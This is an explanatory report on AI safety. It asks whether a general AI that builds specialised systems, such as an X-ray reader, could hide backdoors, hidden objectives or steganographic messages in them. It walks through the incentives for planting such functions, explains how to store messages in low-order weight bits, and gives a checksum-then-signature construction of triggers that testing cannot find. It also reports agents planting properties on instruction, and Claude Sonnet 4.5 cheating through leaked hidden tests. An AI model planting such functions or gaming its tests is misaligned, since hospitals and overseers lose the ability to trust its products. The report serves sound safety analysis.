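# Hidden influence in specialised AI systems built by an AI designer

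## What would it mean to let a general AI build only specialised systems?

Hidden influence in AI-built systems is a topic in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. It arises from a proposal to use a very capable general AI without ever letting it act in the world on its own. People would instead give it bounded tasks, each limited in scope, time and effort and finished once the AI delivers its result. Many of these tasks would be to build specialised AI systems, such as one that reads X-rays or one that translates contracts. People would use those systems, and the general AI would do nothing until given another task. The worry is that it could hide its own influence in the systems it builds.

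In this report, the designer is the general AI that people ask to build a specialised system. The product is the system it delivers, usually a trained model. The specification is what people asked the product to do, including the tests it must pass. An auditor is a person or program that examines the product for anything beyond the specification.

For example, a hospital network might want a system that reads chest X-rays. The system receives an X-ray and returns either "refer" (a doctor should look at this patient) or "do not refer". It is a neural network with 10 million weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. It combines the X-ray's pixel values with these weights, layer after layer, to produce a single score. The answer depends on whether that score is above or below a threshold.

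A training program sets the weights automatically, starting from random values. It runs labelled X-rays through the network, measures how far the answers are from the labels, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats these steps many thousands of times. The random seed is the number that starts the program's random-number generator, so it determines the initial weights and the order of the images. Changing only the seed leads training to a different set of 10 million numbers.

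### Bounded tasks and the calculator

One version of the proposal comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wrote much of the material on AI alignment (the problem of getting an AI to pursue what people intend) for Arbital, an online reference work. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with a bounded amount of effort. An order might be to paint one car pink, rather than to make as many cars pink as possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a machine a Genie, as opposed to a Sovereign, which pursues long-term goals by its own judgement.

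A Genie is expected to have practical advantages. It can ask its user about an ambiguous order, if it notices the ambiguity, and it needs only as much power as the task takes. Its users only have to describe how to do one task safely, which may be far easier than describing everything people value. Arbital describes the improvement as a step down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". It also warns of a continuing moral hazard, because users control a powerful tool each time they give an order.

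A stricter variant also limits how the AI changes itself. In Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, the first decisive AI runs on algorithms that humans understand, perhaps on a very large computing cluster, and does not modify itself extensively. People continuously monitor its processes and the problems it is solving. This would make several hard problems much simpler, including keeping an AI's goals stable while it rewrites itself. The AI would lack whatever capability self-improvement would have brought, and nobody knows how much that is.

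A ban on self-modification covers less than it seems to. Arbital gives the example of calculators, which humans built because they wanted to do arithmetic differently from the way their brains do it and could not rewrite their brains. Similarly, an AI whose way of thinking differs widely from the way it would prefer to think might leave its own algorithm alone and build an outside object to do the thinking. Constant supervision might catch most such cases but still miss some.

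The example is especially relevant to an AI designer, because its job is to build thinking objects outside itself. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* raises the same problem for an AI that must not model minds in detail, since it might create models of humans outside itself. The page suggests that preventing this could be part of "a general agenda against self-modification and subagent creation". A designer of specialised AI cannot follow that agenda fully, because building an X-ray reader, for example, means creating a new AI system.

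Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments under the known-algorithm page. He saw no meaningful distinction between self-modification and AI systems doing AI design. He argued that people who can solve the control problem for the known-algorithm AI don't face a new kind of problem when that AI designs its successor. If they haven't solved it, they have already lost, and if the AI then builds further AIs that nobody controls, "it's not like we are losing any more". On this view, a designer hiding something in its product is a symptom of an earlier failure, which was building a designer inclined to do so.

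Christiano did describe a case in which the distinction would matter. If a project developed AI slowly and stopped every outside competitor, its own AI might still create competitors inside the project, which might gain power quickly or hide while they grow. A local failure would then become a catastrophe, though he thought this required an extreme view of how fast AI takes off.

Yudkowsky answered that this was the worrying class of scenarios. He thought AI algorithms that create other AI algorithms would very probably help "not at all" with control, and cited Eurisko, a program that achieved some self-improvement while its author, Douglas Lenat, had to deal with every control problem himself. Christiano remained unconvinced. The largest gap he could see was that people can validate work on AI capability by experiment, while validating work on control may require consulting a human, and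 he thought there was a good chance of working around that.

Christiano is right about where the fault lies, but the product still matters. People limit an AI's tasks because they cannot tell whether it is misaligned, that is, whether it is pursuing something they do not want. If it is, the damage depends a good deal on what it produces. An X-ray reader it designed may run in hundreds of hospitals for ten years, long after the designer has finished the task and perhaps been switched off. Limiting the designer's task does not limit where, or for how long, the resulting system is used.

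### Drexler's specialists

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, started from harsher assumptions than a known algorithm under constant watch. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, supposed that AI had reached the threshold of rapid self-improvement, that its contents were effectively opaque, that commercial and other pressures ensured its use, and that nobody had an adequate solution to the dangers. He then asked what people could safely get out of such a system. His answer begins with an operation:

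Improve(base AI, object AI, metric) → new AI

The base AI rewrites the object AI to do better on a metric. "Intelligence distillation" uses size as the metric, rather than the more obvious choice of intelligence. The new AI must have the shortest possible description, in bits, while still passing a broad range of tests of its ability to learn. Knowledge of vocabulary, history and most of chemistry takes up many bits and isn't needed for learning in general, so it drops out, leaving a compact learner that knows very little about the world.

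People then teach copies of this learner one specialty each, using material they have audited. Drexler calls this control over the input "knowledge metering". A second distillation can remove the ability to learn, and restarting the system from a fixed state for every job prevents it from accumulating information. The hospital's reader would begin as a nearly empty learner and be taught from chest X-rays and labels, with no text about politics or its own makers.

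Drexler anticipated the objection that, in an adversarial situation, plans might be embedded in structures that the task needs, in a form meant to make the plans hard to find and remove. He replied that distillation would replace these structures with new, compact ones that have a similar function, and that "needlessly complex structures need not be understood to be discarded".

Distillation is a good answer to clutter, but a weaker one when the AI under suspicion does the distilling. In Drexler's central formula, the same initial AI is both the rewriter and the thing rewritten. The outcome is the most compact system that the AI "could construct", but a buyer sees only the one it did construct, and no general method exists for computing the shortest description of anything. If a few hundred of the reader's 10 million weights served another purpose, the product would still look compact. Drexler's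 remedy is to avoid the adversarial situation by restarting development from an earlier, unproblematic copy of the AI, which requires someone to know which copy that is. He also granted that his techniques cannot ensure safety by themselves, though his reason was that people could combine safe specialists into an unsafe whole.

Four years later, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) extended the idea to AI development in general. In Drexler's model of "comprehensive AI services", general intelligence takes the form of a growing stock of services, one of which develops new services. Development is separate from use, so a translation system doesn't need to contain the machinery that built it. A stable product made for one purpose is also well suited to extensive testing before release. Building such a system is itself a bounded task, because designing it for a given job, with given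 computing resources and in an acceptably short time, involves no open-ended activity in the world.

Drexler also argued that, contrary to a common fear, strong optimisation for a bounded task constrains a system, just as a car built for racing cannot carry a load of passengers. If optimisation penalises the use of computation, it removes off-task abilities, because they use computation without improving performance on the task. On this view, well-optimised components of a development system would have no spare time to think about world domination.

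Drexler's argument gives a reason to expect that training will remove wasteful functions. Whether it also applies to functions that a designer adds deliberately depends on how much computing they use. He wrote that a trained system might perform unknown tasks, but not ones that are "both costly and irrelevant to external objectives", so an unwanted function that used little computing could remain. He also acknowledged that deep learning is opaque and may remain so, and that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. Where the designers are untrusted, he relied on competition among diverse systems, which he thought would make collusion fragile.

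General AI systems already build some specialised systems. *MLE-Bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests language-model agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to train the best model for a given dataset. An agent receives the data and a task description, and a script grades its predictions. In October 2024 the best agent reached medal level in about 17% of the competitions. By February 2026 two agents had reached 61%. Another had reached 78%, but its developers acknowledged that it used leaked test labels.

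Medical tasks looked harder for coding agents. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2026) assembled 20 challenges from medical-imaging competitions and described coding agents as still ineffective on complex, domain-specific scientific problems, citing long training cycles and the specialised work of preparing and validating data. Those agents would have struggled to build an X-ray reader fit for hospitals, though the Kaggle figures rose from 17% to 61% in about sixteen months.

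### What a specification leaves open

The proposal seems to offer a simple safeguard: test the product and accept it only if it passes. But tests settle what a product does on the inputs in the tests, and many different models can pass the same ones. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave this gap a precise form. Let F be the set of all models that a given network can become, one for each function its weights can express. Let P be the source of the training data, for instance chest X-rays from the network's own hospitals with doctors' labels. The risk of a model f is its average error on fresh cases from that source:

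R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P

Here X is an image, Y is its correct label, and ℓ measures how wrong the model's answer is. Training searches for a model with low risk, and the usual final test estimates that risk on images the developers held back from training. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models whose risk is close to the lowest. D'Amour and colleagues call the set of these models F\*. The usual test cannot tell them apart because their risks are nearly the same.

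The members of F\* can nevertheless behave very differently elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues retrained production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. Models that performed equally well on held-back data performed differently on stress tests, which probe a model with specially designed inputs. Some copies did well and others did poorly, which suggests that the training data were not simply wrong for the job, since every copy should then have failed in the same way. The team found this variation in every application it examined.

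Suppose the hospital tests its X-ray reader on 10,000 images. The yes-or-no answers contain at most 10,000 bits of information, while the reader's 10 million weights, stored at 32 bits each, take up 320 million bits. This rough comparison shows why a test of this size cannot determine what the weights compute on every other image. The ratio does not measure the number of working models, because most settings of the weights give a useless reader and many give identical answers.

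A test can also reward the wrong thing. In one *MLE-Bench* competition, about requests for free pizza, a field in the data reveals whether each request succeeded. A model can score perfectly by reading that field, and so meet the specification as graded without having learned what makes a request succeed.

More tests narrow the choice of models. D'Amour and colleagues describe tests that score subgroups separately, tests on data that differ from the training data in a known way, and tests that alter one input and compare the answers. The hospital could check the reader by age group, try it on images from another make of scanner, and darken an image slightly to see whether the answer flips. Each check adds a requirement to the specification, but a great many models still satisfy the longer list. The hospital can't fall back on a definition of the task either. Drexler observed that machine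 translation is developed without a formal specification of what it means to translate; the task is implicit in the training data, the scoring and the limits on resources. He counted that as an advantage because builders can do without a definition, but it also leaves an auditor without one.

In ordinary engineering, chance determines which member of F\* goes into use, but under the proposal the designer can choose. It could train fifty readers that all pass, compare them on images the hospital will never test, and deliver the one it prefers. It also controls the training, so it could make the kind it prefers more likely to appear. All the constructions of hidden influence exploit this freedom, which the designer has unless people can require a product whose whole behaviour they can check.

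### Backdoors, hidden objectives and hidden channels

Hidden influence is any function in the product that the designer does not disclose and that serves a purpose outside the specification. If the designer tells the hospital that the image reader also records image quality, the recording is a feature. A defect that serves no purpose is an error rather than hidden influence, even if it is well hidden.

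A backdoor is a planted function that changes the product's output when a particular input pattern or situation, called the trigger, appears. For example, the X-ray reader might work as ordered on every normal image but answer "do not refer" whenever an image contains a certain faint pattern. For some backdoors, making the trigger requires secret information, called the key, so anyone without it is unlikely to produce the trigger by accident.

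A hidden objective is an undisclosed goal that the product pursues across situations, including some it was not trained on. An image reader with such a goal might skew borderline answers to make the hospital more dependent on the designer's next version, and adjust how it skewed them when the hospital changed its procedures. This would require much more capability than a fixed response to a pattern, and it is doubtful that a small image classifier could do it at all.

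The third form, a steganographic channel, hides a message inside weights, data or outputs that look ordinary. It need not alter any diagnosis. For example, the last few binary digits of each weight barely affect the reader's answers, so the designer could store a long message in those digits across 10 million weights. The message might be meant for another AI system or for a later copy of the designer.

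Ordinary error can look much like the first of these. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous. An ink mark could sway the diagnosis much as a trigger would, but nobody had planted it. The association was in the data, and using it helped a model score well on that data. A flaw that varies with the random seed has a different cause. The data don't determine that part of the model's behaviour, so it depends on chance, whereas with hidden influence the designer chooses it.

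So an auditor who finds that a mark on the image changes the answer cannot tell from that alone which of the three has happened. The origin still affects how hard the cause is to find. An accidental flaw lies wherever the data and the seed happened to leave it, so wider testing has a fair chance of finding it. A designer that knows the specification knows which inputs the tests cover and can plant a function outside them.

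## Why would a designer with a bounded task add anything hidden?

A designer that can choose among models that pass every test could hide something in the one it delivers, but that freedom gives it no reason to. The proposal relies on the designer having no reason to hide anything. An AI whose only goal is to deliver a working X-ray reader, and which then has no goals until the next order, has no use for a function that takes effect in a hospital five years later. Hidden influence could still get into the X-ray reader in four ways.

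In deliberate planting, the designer has goals beyond the task and uses the product to pursue them. In planting on instruction, a person who wants influence over the hospital tells the designer to add something hidden, or trains it in advance to do so. In inheritance, the designer unintentionally passes on its own traits, for instance by labelling unclear images according to its own leanings. In contamination, the designer has picked up a harmful habit from its own training or feedback, and the habit turns up in whatever it builds. Only deliberate planting requires the designer to have goals beyond the task, so proving that it has none would not rule out the other three.

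### What deliberate planting requires

A designer considering whether to plant something faces a gamble, which a rough formula can describe. Let s be the chance that the hidden function still works once the hospital is using the reader, u the chance that someone or something then makes use of it, and V what that use is worth to the designer. Let d be the chance that an auditor finds the function, and C what discovery would cost the designer, such as retraining or the loss of later tasks. Planting pays if

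s · u · V > d · C

The proposal assumes a designer for which V is zero, so planting a hidden function is never worthwhile, however poor the auditors are. But giving an AI a small task doesn't limit the goals it acquired in training. Suppose V is a thousand times C and auditors find one planted function in ten. Planting is then worthwhile if s · u exceeds one in ten thousand.

The designer needs a particular ability to judge each of the terms s, d and u. To judge s, it must predict what will happen to the reader in deployment. The hospital might retrain the reader on its own images, compress the weights to run on cheaper hardware, or buy new scanners, and any of these could destroy the function. To judge d, the designer must predict what the auditor will do, including which images the tests will contain and whether anyone will inspect the weights.

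To judge u, the designer must be able to count on someone or something to use the influence later, because the designer will be idle once it has delivered the reader. A backdoor needs someone to present the trigger, or an event that will happen anyway, such as the arrival of a date. A steganographic channel needs a recipient who knows where to look. A hidden objective can work without outside help, but only if the product is capable enough to act on it.

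One possible helper is another copy of the designer. If the hospital orders a second system next year, the copy that builds it may remember nothing of the first job, but it would have the same weights, so it might look in the places where it would have hidden something itself. It is hard to say how well this would work, and it would fail if people gave the second job to a different AI.

A designer that lacks these abilities might still try to plant something hidden. It would misjudge the odds and do it clumsily, so auditors would have a better chance of finding it. Withholding the abilities therefore makes deliberate planting less likely to succeed, but it doesn't remove the motive.

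### Can people withhold those abilities?

Arbital's behaviorist genie is a proposed AI that would be kept from modelling minds in detail, though it could still be extremely good at understanding material objects and technology. The restriction is meant partly to keep the AI from manipulating its programmers and from modelling distant superintelligences. A designer of this kind could not work out what a human auditor would think of checking, and would have trouble predicting whether a person or another AI would later use anything hidden it had planted.

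The restriction has a gap, because the auditor may be a program. If the hospital's test consists of a script and 10,000 images, the designer can predict it by understanding software, without understanding minds. Much of deployment also depends on scanners, file formats and update schedules. If the trigger is a date, the designer doesn't need to count on any person. If people check a product only with automated tests, an AI that knew nothing about people could still estimate s, u and d fairly well.

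A further difficulty is that designing for users requires some understanding of them. The X-ray labels record doctors' judgements, which vary from doctor to doctor. The best threshold for "refer" depends partly on how many false alarms the staff will tolerate before they ignore the system. A contract translator has to grasp what the parties meant. Arbital's list of requirements includes a reliable way to detect every attempt by the AI to model a human, even when it is modelling something that humans only partly affect. Chest X-rays labelled by doctors clearly fit that description.

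People could approve subjects one at a time, for example by letting the designer study how radiologists label images but not how hospitals test new software. Arbital considers such a whitelist and points out that it would take a lot of supervision, particularly if the AI tried to open a new subject every second. The two subjects also probably can't be separated so neatly, since knowing what radiologists tend to overlook helps with both.

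Arbital calls the limit on modelling minds "a very severe restriction", and a commenter under the page thought people were unlikely to accept such a loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. The commenter also found it hard to imagine an AI that people could more or less control until it started thinking about humans, and suspected that any such failure would point to a deeper fault. If the designer is building a system that predicts when a turbine bearing will wear out, the restriction might do little harm to the designer's work while removing part of what it would need to hide influence deliberately. If the system reads X-rays or contracts, the restriction would make the designer worse at its job.

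### How much of AI development AI does now

All four routes assume that an AI does enough of the building for people to overlook what it adds. Some of the most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

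Anthropic defined "leads" using a scale from Epoch AI, a research institute, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). AL4 counts as leading: a person gives a general instruction and supervises, and the AI does most of the task. At AL3 it can do large portions of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work had reached AL3 or higher, and no measured area had reached AL5.

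Anthropic compiled the index from its internal records, including Slack messages, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the measurement. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries its own risk.

At this scale, human supervisors see a small part of the work. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, while automated review passed about 50 high-priority cases a week to humans. According to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, agents directed by employees worked roughly six times as many hours as the employees did, and 19 times as many in research.

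A newer and more independent account appeared on 5 November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the findings. Since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI. AI mostly helped by assisting human researchers, who remained in control, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

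Outsiders cannot fully check these findings either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

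On the same day, METR published a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

These figures come from supervised work on general language models at one company, and they don't measure how well an AI builds specialised products alone. Researchers are also developing benchmarks, such as PostTrainBench (Rank et al., 2026), for agents that carry out whole stages of model training. Still, an AI already resembles the designer in the proposal when it completes most of a research task from a short prompt and hands the result to people who saw only some of the steps.

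### Instruction and inheritance

A person who directs the designer can supply whatever it lacks. A corrupt supplier, for example, may know the hospital and how its staff test new software, and may be there later to use the influence. Limiting the designer's goals then offers little protection, because planting the influence is part of the task and is finished when the task is. The addition might be a backdoor for committing a single fraud, or it might be a secret loyalty, meaning a concealed disposition to favour a particular person or organisation. An employee at the company that trains the designer could also teach it to add the same function to every product, including those that honest customers order.

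Some AI agents can already carry out such an instruction. *RSI Control* (Zhou and Sehwag, 2026) found that agents told to plant a property in a small model succeeded without spoiling their main task in 36% of 374 runs.

An agent that plants something hidden when told to has shown that it can do so and that it will follow the order. It has not shown what it would do if someone simply asked for a good X-ray reader. The result is therefore directly relevant to the danger from a dishonest person who gives such an order. As for agents that might plant something on their own initiative, the result only makes it less likely that AI systems would be incapable of it. Evidence that they are inclined to do it has to come from agents that nobody told to plant anything.

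The reader can inherit a leaning from its designer without anyone ordering or planning it. Building the reader involves many small choices, such as which images to discard, how to label the unclear ones, and which of fifty readers that pass the tests to deliver. If the designer regularly leans one way in these choices, the reader may lean the same way. When one language model writes training data for another, the second can pick up a trait of the first even if the data have no visible connection to that trait, an effect known as subliminal learning.

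What the product can inherit depends on what it can do. A system that can give only two answers cannot inherit a political opinion, but it could inherit a habit of deciding borderline cases in one direction. A contract translator might inherit a preference for wording that favours the larger party. Such a quirk is an ordinary error as long as it serves no one's purpose. If the designer notices the quirk, finds that it suits its own goals and keeps quiet, the quirk counts as deliberately planted.

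### Contamination through feedback

Thompson's compiler, a classic 1984 demonstration, could put a backdoor back into each new version of itself. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) asked whether something similar could happen to AI coding agents that rewrite themselves. They studied three research systems: the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and Hyperagents. Each system attempts a set of programming tasks, examines its results, revises its own tools or standing instructions, and tries again, while its language model stays the same. The attacker in the study controlled only the practice tasks and could not change the agent or the model.

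The main experiment concerned certificates, which let a program confirm that it has reached the real website. In five poisoned tasks, the test servers presented certificates that a program would reject if it checked them, so only a program that skipped the check could pass. Skipping it is sometimes legitimate, for example on a company's internal server. A clean set of tasks was identical except that the certificates were valid. The agents then revised themselves, for four to twelve rounds in most runs. Afterwards, the researchers gave them ten neutral tasks, three times each, in which nothing called for skipping the check.

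Agents that had practised on the clean tasks never included the flaw. How often it appeared after practice on the poisoned tasks varied sharply by system and model. Each fraction in the table is the share of neutral solutions with the flaw in one run. The last column covers a separate experiment with a keyword backdoor.

| System | Language model | Certificate flaw | Keyword backdoor, when tests required it |
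|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30/30, 30/30 | Habit never formed |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30/30, 30/30 | Habit never formed |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30/30 | Not reported |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified | Qwen3.5-397B | 30/30, 30/30 | 12/30, 0/30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified | gpt-oss-120b | 0/30, 0/30 | Habit never formed |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0/30, 0/30 | Not reported |

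The Darwin Gödel Machine's original instructions were to make general improvements and avoid fixes for particular tasks. In early trials, those instructions kept it from building the kind of tool that could spread the flaw, so Roesner and Kohno rewrote them to study the rest of the process. An attacker who controlled only the tasks could not have made that change. Roesner and Kohno think the original protection was accidental, since nobody had written the instructions with security in mind.

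The keyword experiment comes closer to a backdoor in the strict sense. The planted function made a record-handling program return all its records when a request contained a particular word. In four runs where the practice tests did not require this function, it never transferred to neutral tasks. When the tests did require it, one run produced it in 12 of 30 solutions. A second run with the same model and system produced none, and single runs with three other combinations never formed the habit. The 12 of 30 result also calls for caution, because most of the other 18 solutions were too malformed to work.

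The agents tended to treat the keyword as a quirk of the practice material. By contrast, code that skips a certificate check is familiar, and models can already write it. This evidence suggests that bad feedback can turn a common poor practice into a general habit much more easily than it can implant an arbitrary secret function.

The certificate habit was hard to remove once it had formed. The researchers took one contaminated agent from each system and let it keep revising itself with the clean tasks. The flaw still appeared in 28, 30 and 30 of 30 solutions. A general security benchmark, to which they had added a certificate task, gave almost the same result, with 27, 30 and 30. Only tasks designed with knowledge of the original poison reduced the counts much, to 8, 0 and 0. Hyperagents was the only system that deleted the harmful instruction.

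The flaw could arise in these systems without any intent to add it. SICA submits each proposed change to three AI reviewers, and in the runs with Qwen3.5-397B, all three endorsed skipping the check everywhere because it improved the score. In the run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent called the behaviour a "security anti-pattern" and proposed restricting it, but the reviewers asked only for simpler wording, and the instruction stayed unchanged.

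The same thing could happen to a designer of medical systems. Suppose its practice tasks came from a hospital whose scanner wrongly marked many good images as unusable, so only image readers that ignored the marks scored well. The designer might learn to ignore quality marks in general and build readers for other hospitals that make diagnoses from images the readers should have rejected. This is an extrapolation, since the agents in the study wrote ordinary programs rather than training image classifiers. Their practice sets were also small and contained only poisoned tasks, so it is unknown whether a few such tasks in a large, otherwise sound collection would have the same effect.

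In preliminary runs of the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes cheated without being asked to. The version history of the practice tasks accidentally included the hidden tests and reference answers, and the model retrieved them to pass. The researchers closed this leak before the main experiments. The behaviour shows that the model will sometimes pass a test by unintended means, which matters for a designer whose product only has to pass, but it isn't evidence that the model wants to influence anything after the task is over.

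The flaws the contaminated agents wrote were also easy to see. Roesner and Kohno expected ordinary code analysis to catch the certificate flaw, because the agents switched off the check openly and unconditionally. An agent that has picked up a bad habit has no reason to hide it, but a designer that plants something deliberately, or on a dishonest person's orders, would look for a function that the auditor's tests cannot reach.

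## Can a designer plant a trigger that testing will not find?

A designer can plant such a trigger in any classifier, as long as ordinary cryptography is secure. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this, and introduces the problem with a story in which a bank hires a company called Snoogle to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The bank tests the classifier on applications it has held back, finds it accurate and starts using it. But Snoogle has built in a way to get any application approved by changing a few bits of it, such as the lowest digits of the amount requested. It sells these changes to applicants as a "profile-cleaning" service.

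In the hospital's case, the designer has Snoogle's role. Anyone who holds the designer's secret can choose the X-ray reader's answer by altering a few pixels. The hospital wants to discover this before any patient depends on the system.

### What counts as a backdoor

The formal definition involves three procedures. P is again the source of labelled X-rays, and the possible answers are +1 for "refer" and −1 for "do not refer".

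Train(P) → h

Backdoor(P) → (h′, key)

Activate(x, key) → x′

Train is the honest procedure, and it returns a clean model h. A dishonest designer runs Backdoor instead, which returns a model h′ together with a key. Activate uses the key to turn an image x into a similar image x′ on which the model gives the opposite answer:

h′(x′) = −h′(x), with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ

The second condition keeps the change to the image below a fixed size γ. Backdoor and Activate together form a backdoor if they meet these conditions, even if it is crude enough for any auditor to find.

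An undetectable backdoor must also pass a test that is easiest to describe as a game. Someone tosses a coin and gives the auditor a model made either by Train or by Backdoor. The auditor examines the model and guesses which procedure made it. A blind guess is right half the time. If no efficient auditor can do noticeably better, the two kinds of model are computationally indistinguishable and the backdoor is undetectable. For an auditor A that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor, the condition is

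| Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h′) = 1] | ≤ a negligible amount

"Efficient" means that the auditor's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the security parameter, which sets the length of the key. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on as n grows. The definition limits the auditor's time because an auditor with unlimited time could try every possible image.

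Whether an auditor can find a trigger also depends on their access. A black-box auditor can only submit images and look at the answers, while a white-box auditor can read every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues proved their black-box result for every classifier, but their white-box results only for certain simple networks.

### A first attempt: the checksum

A weaker form of the construction is easier to follow. Suppose each X-ray is 1,024 pixels wide and 1,024 high, and the brightness of each pixel is a whole number. The designer divides the pixels into 128 groups of 8,192. For each group, one bit records whether the number of pixels with odd brightness is odd or even, which gives 128 bits for the whole image. These bits are a checksum, a short value that a program computes from a longer input.

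The designer also picks a secret pattern of 128 bits at random and gives the network a small extra component that compares the checksum with this pattern. If all 128 bits match, the component replaces the network's answer with the one indicated by a particular pixel. Otherwise, the network gives its original answer. Goldwasser and colleagues use the sign of each input number rather than odd and even brightness, but the principle is the same. Neural networks can carry out any fixed calculation on bits, so a designer could add such a component to any network.

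Anyone who knows the pattern and the grouping can trigger the backdoor by changing the brightness of one pixel by a single step in each group that has the wrong bit. This takes at most 128 changes among a million pixels, about 64 on average, and perhaps one more to select the answer. Nobody looking at the X-ray would see a difference.

An auditor who doesn't know the pattern has to hit it by chance. A given image matches with probability 1 in 2¹²⁸, or about 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸. For a billion random tests, the chance of at least one match is about

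10⁹ / 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁻³⁰

or 3 in 10³⁰. At a billion tests per second, the auditor would need more than 10²¹ years for an even chance of success.

Choosing the test images cleverly doesn't help. Each failed test rules out only one of the 2¹²⁸ possible patterns. An image that matches 127 of the 128 bits gets the same ordinary answer as one that matches none, so the auditor can't tell when it is getting closer. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar point about triggers based on hash functions, which scramble an input into a short string. Some defences alter an input slightly and watch how the model reacts, but these triggers don't respond gradually to small changes.

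The checksum already defeats testing, but it has two weaknesses. First, someone who reads the network can find the added component and the secret pattern inside it, and then trigger the backdoor on any image. Second, the same pattern works for every image, so an investigator who knows how the pixels are grouped and obtains one triggered X-ray can work out the pattern by counting. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) describes the second weakness in another construction, where anyone who has seen the single activating value can use it to make many triggered inputs.

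### Replacing the checksum with a signature

A digital signature removes the second weakness and part of the first. Software companies sign their updates so that a phone can check that an update came from them. A signature scheme has three parts. Gen produces a secret signing key and a matching verification key, which can be public. Sign uses the signing key to compute a signature for a message. Verify uses the verification key to accept or reject a message and its signature.

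The construction needs a strongly unforgeable signature scheme. This means that an attacker who has the verification key and can obtain signatures on as many messages as they like still has only a negligible chance of producing a valid message-signature pair they weren't given.

In the backdoored reader, an image has three parts. Several hundred low-order bits, spread over the pixels, hold a possible signature σ. One more bit, y, holds the answer that the attacker wants. Everything else in the image is w. The model is then

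h′(w, y, σ) = the answer chosen by y, if Verify accepts σ as a signature of (w, y)

h′(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ), otherwise

The backdoor's key is the signing key. To trigger the backdoor, Activate writes the desired answer into y, signs w and y together, and writes the signature into the image. Each X-ray needs its own signature, so a signature made for the first patient's image does not work on the second patient's.

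Suppose an auditor finds an image on which h and h′ give different answers. The two models give the same answer unless Verify accepts, so the image must contain a valid signature. The auditor produced that signature without the signing key and so forged it. Any efficient method of finding such an image would therefore be an efficient method of forging signatures, which the scheme rules out.

The same reasoning applies to the guessing game. If none of the auditor's images contains a valid signature, h′ and h give the same output on all of them. The auditor can therefore do better than a blind guess only by forging a signature.

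The argument holds whatever images the auditor submits and whatever kind of classifier the designer started with, but it assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, call this the minimal cryptographic assumption. Nobody has proved it, but most of modern cryptography would fail if it were false. The hospital can't reasonably hope that it is false, because the signatures on its own software would then no longer protect it.

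### What non-replicability adds

The signature version is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing triggered images doesn't help someone who lacks the key make new ones. The formal definition compares an attacker who has only the model with one who can also request triggered versions of any images they choose. The backdoor is non-replicable if the second attacker is at most negligibly better at finding a new pair of similar images that get different answers. Returning a triggered image they have already received doesn't count. The comparison is necessary because many models have such pairs even without a backdoor.

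In the proof, the attacker who has only the model generates its own signing and verification keys, puts the verification key into a copy of the model, and makes as many triggered images for that copy as it likes. It then applies to these images whatever method the other attacker would use on the real ones. Any new pair this method finds can't depend on a fresh signature, since that would be a forgery, so it also works on the original model. The real triggered images therefore gave the other attacker no advantage.

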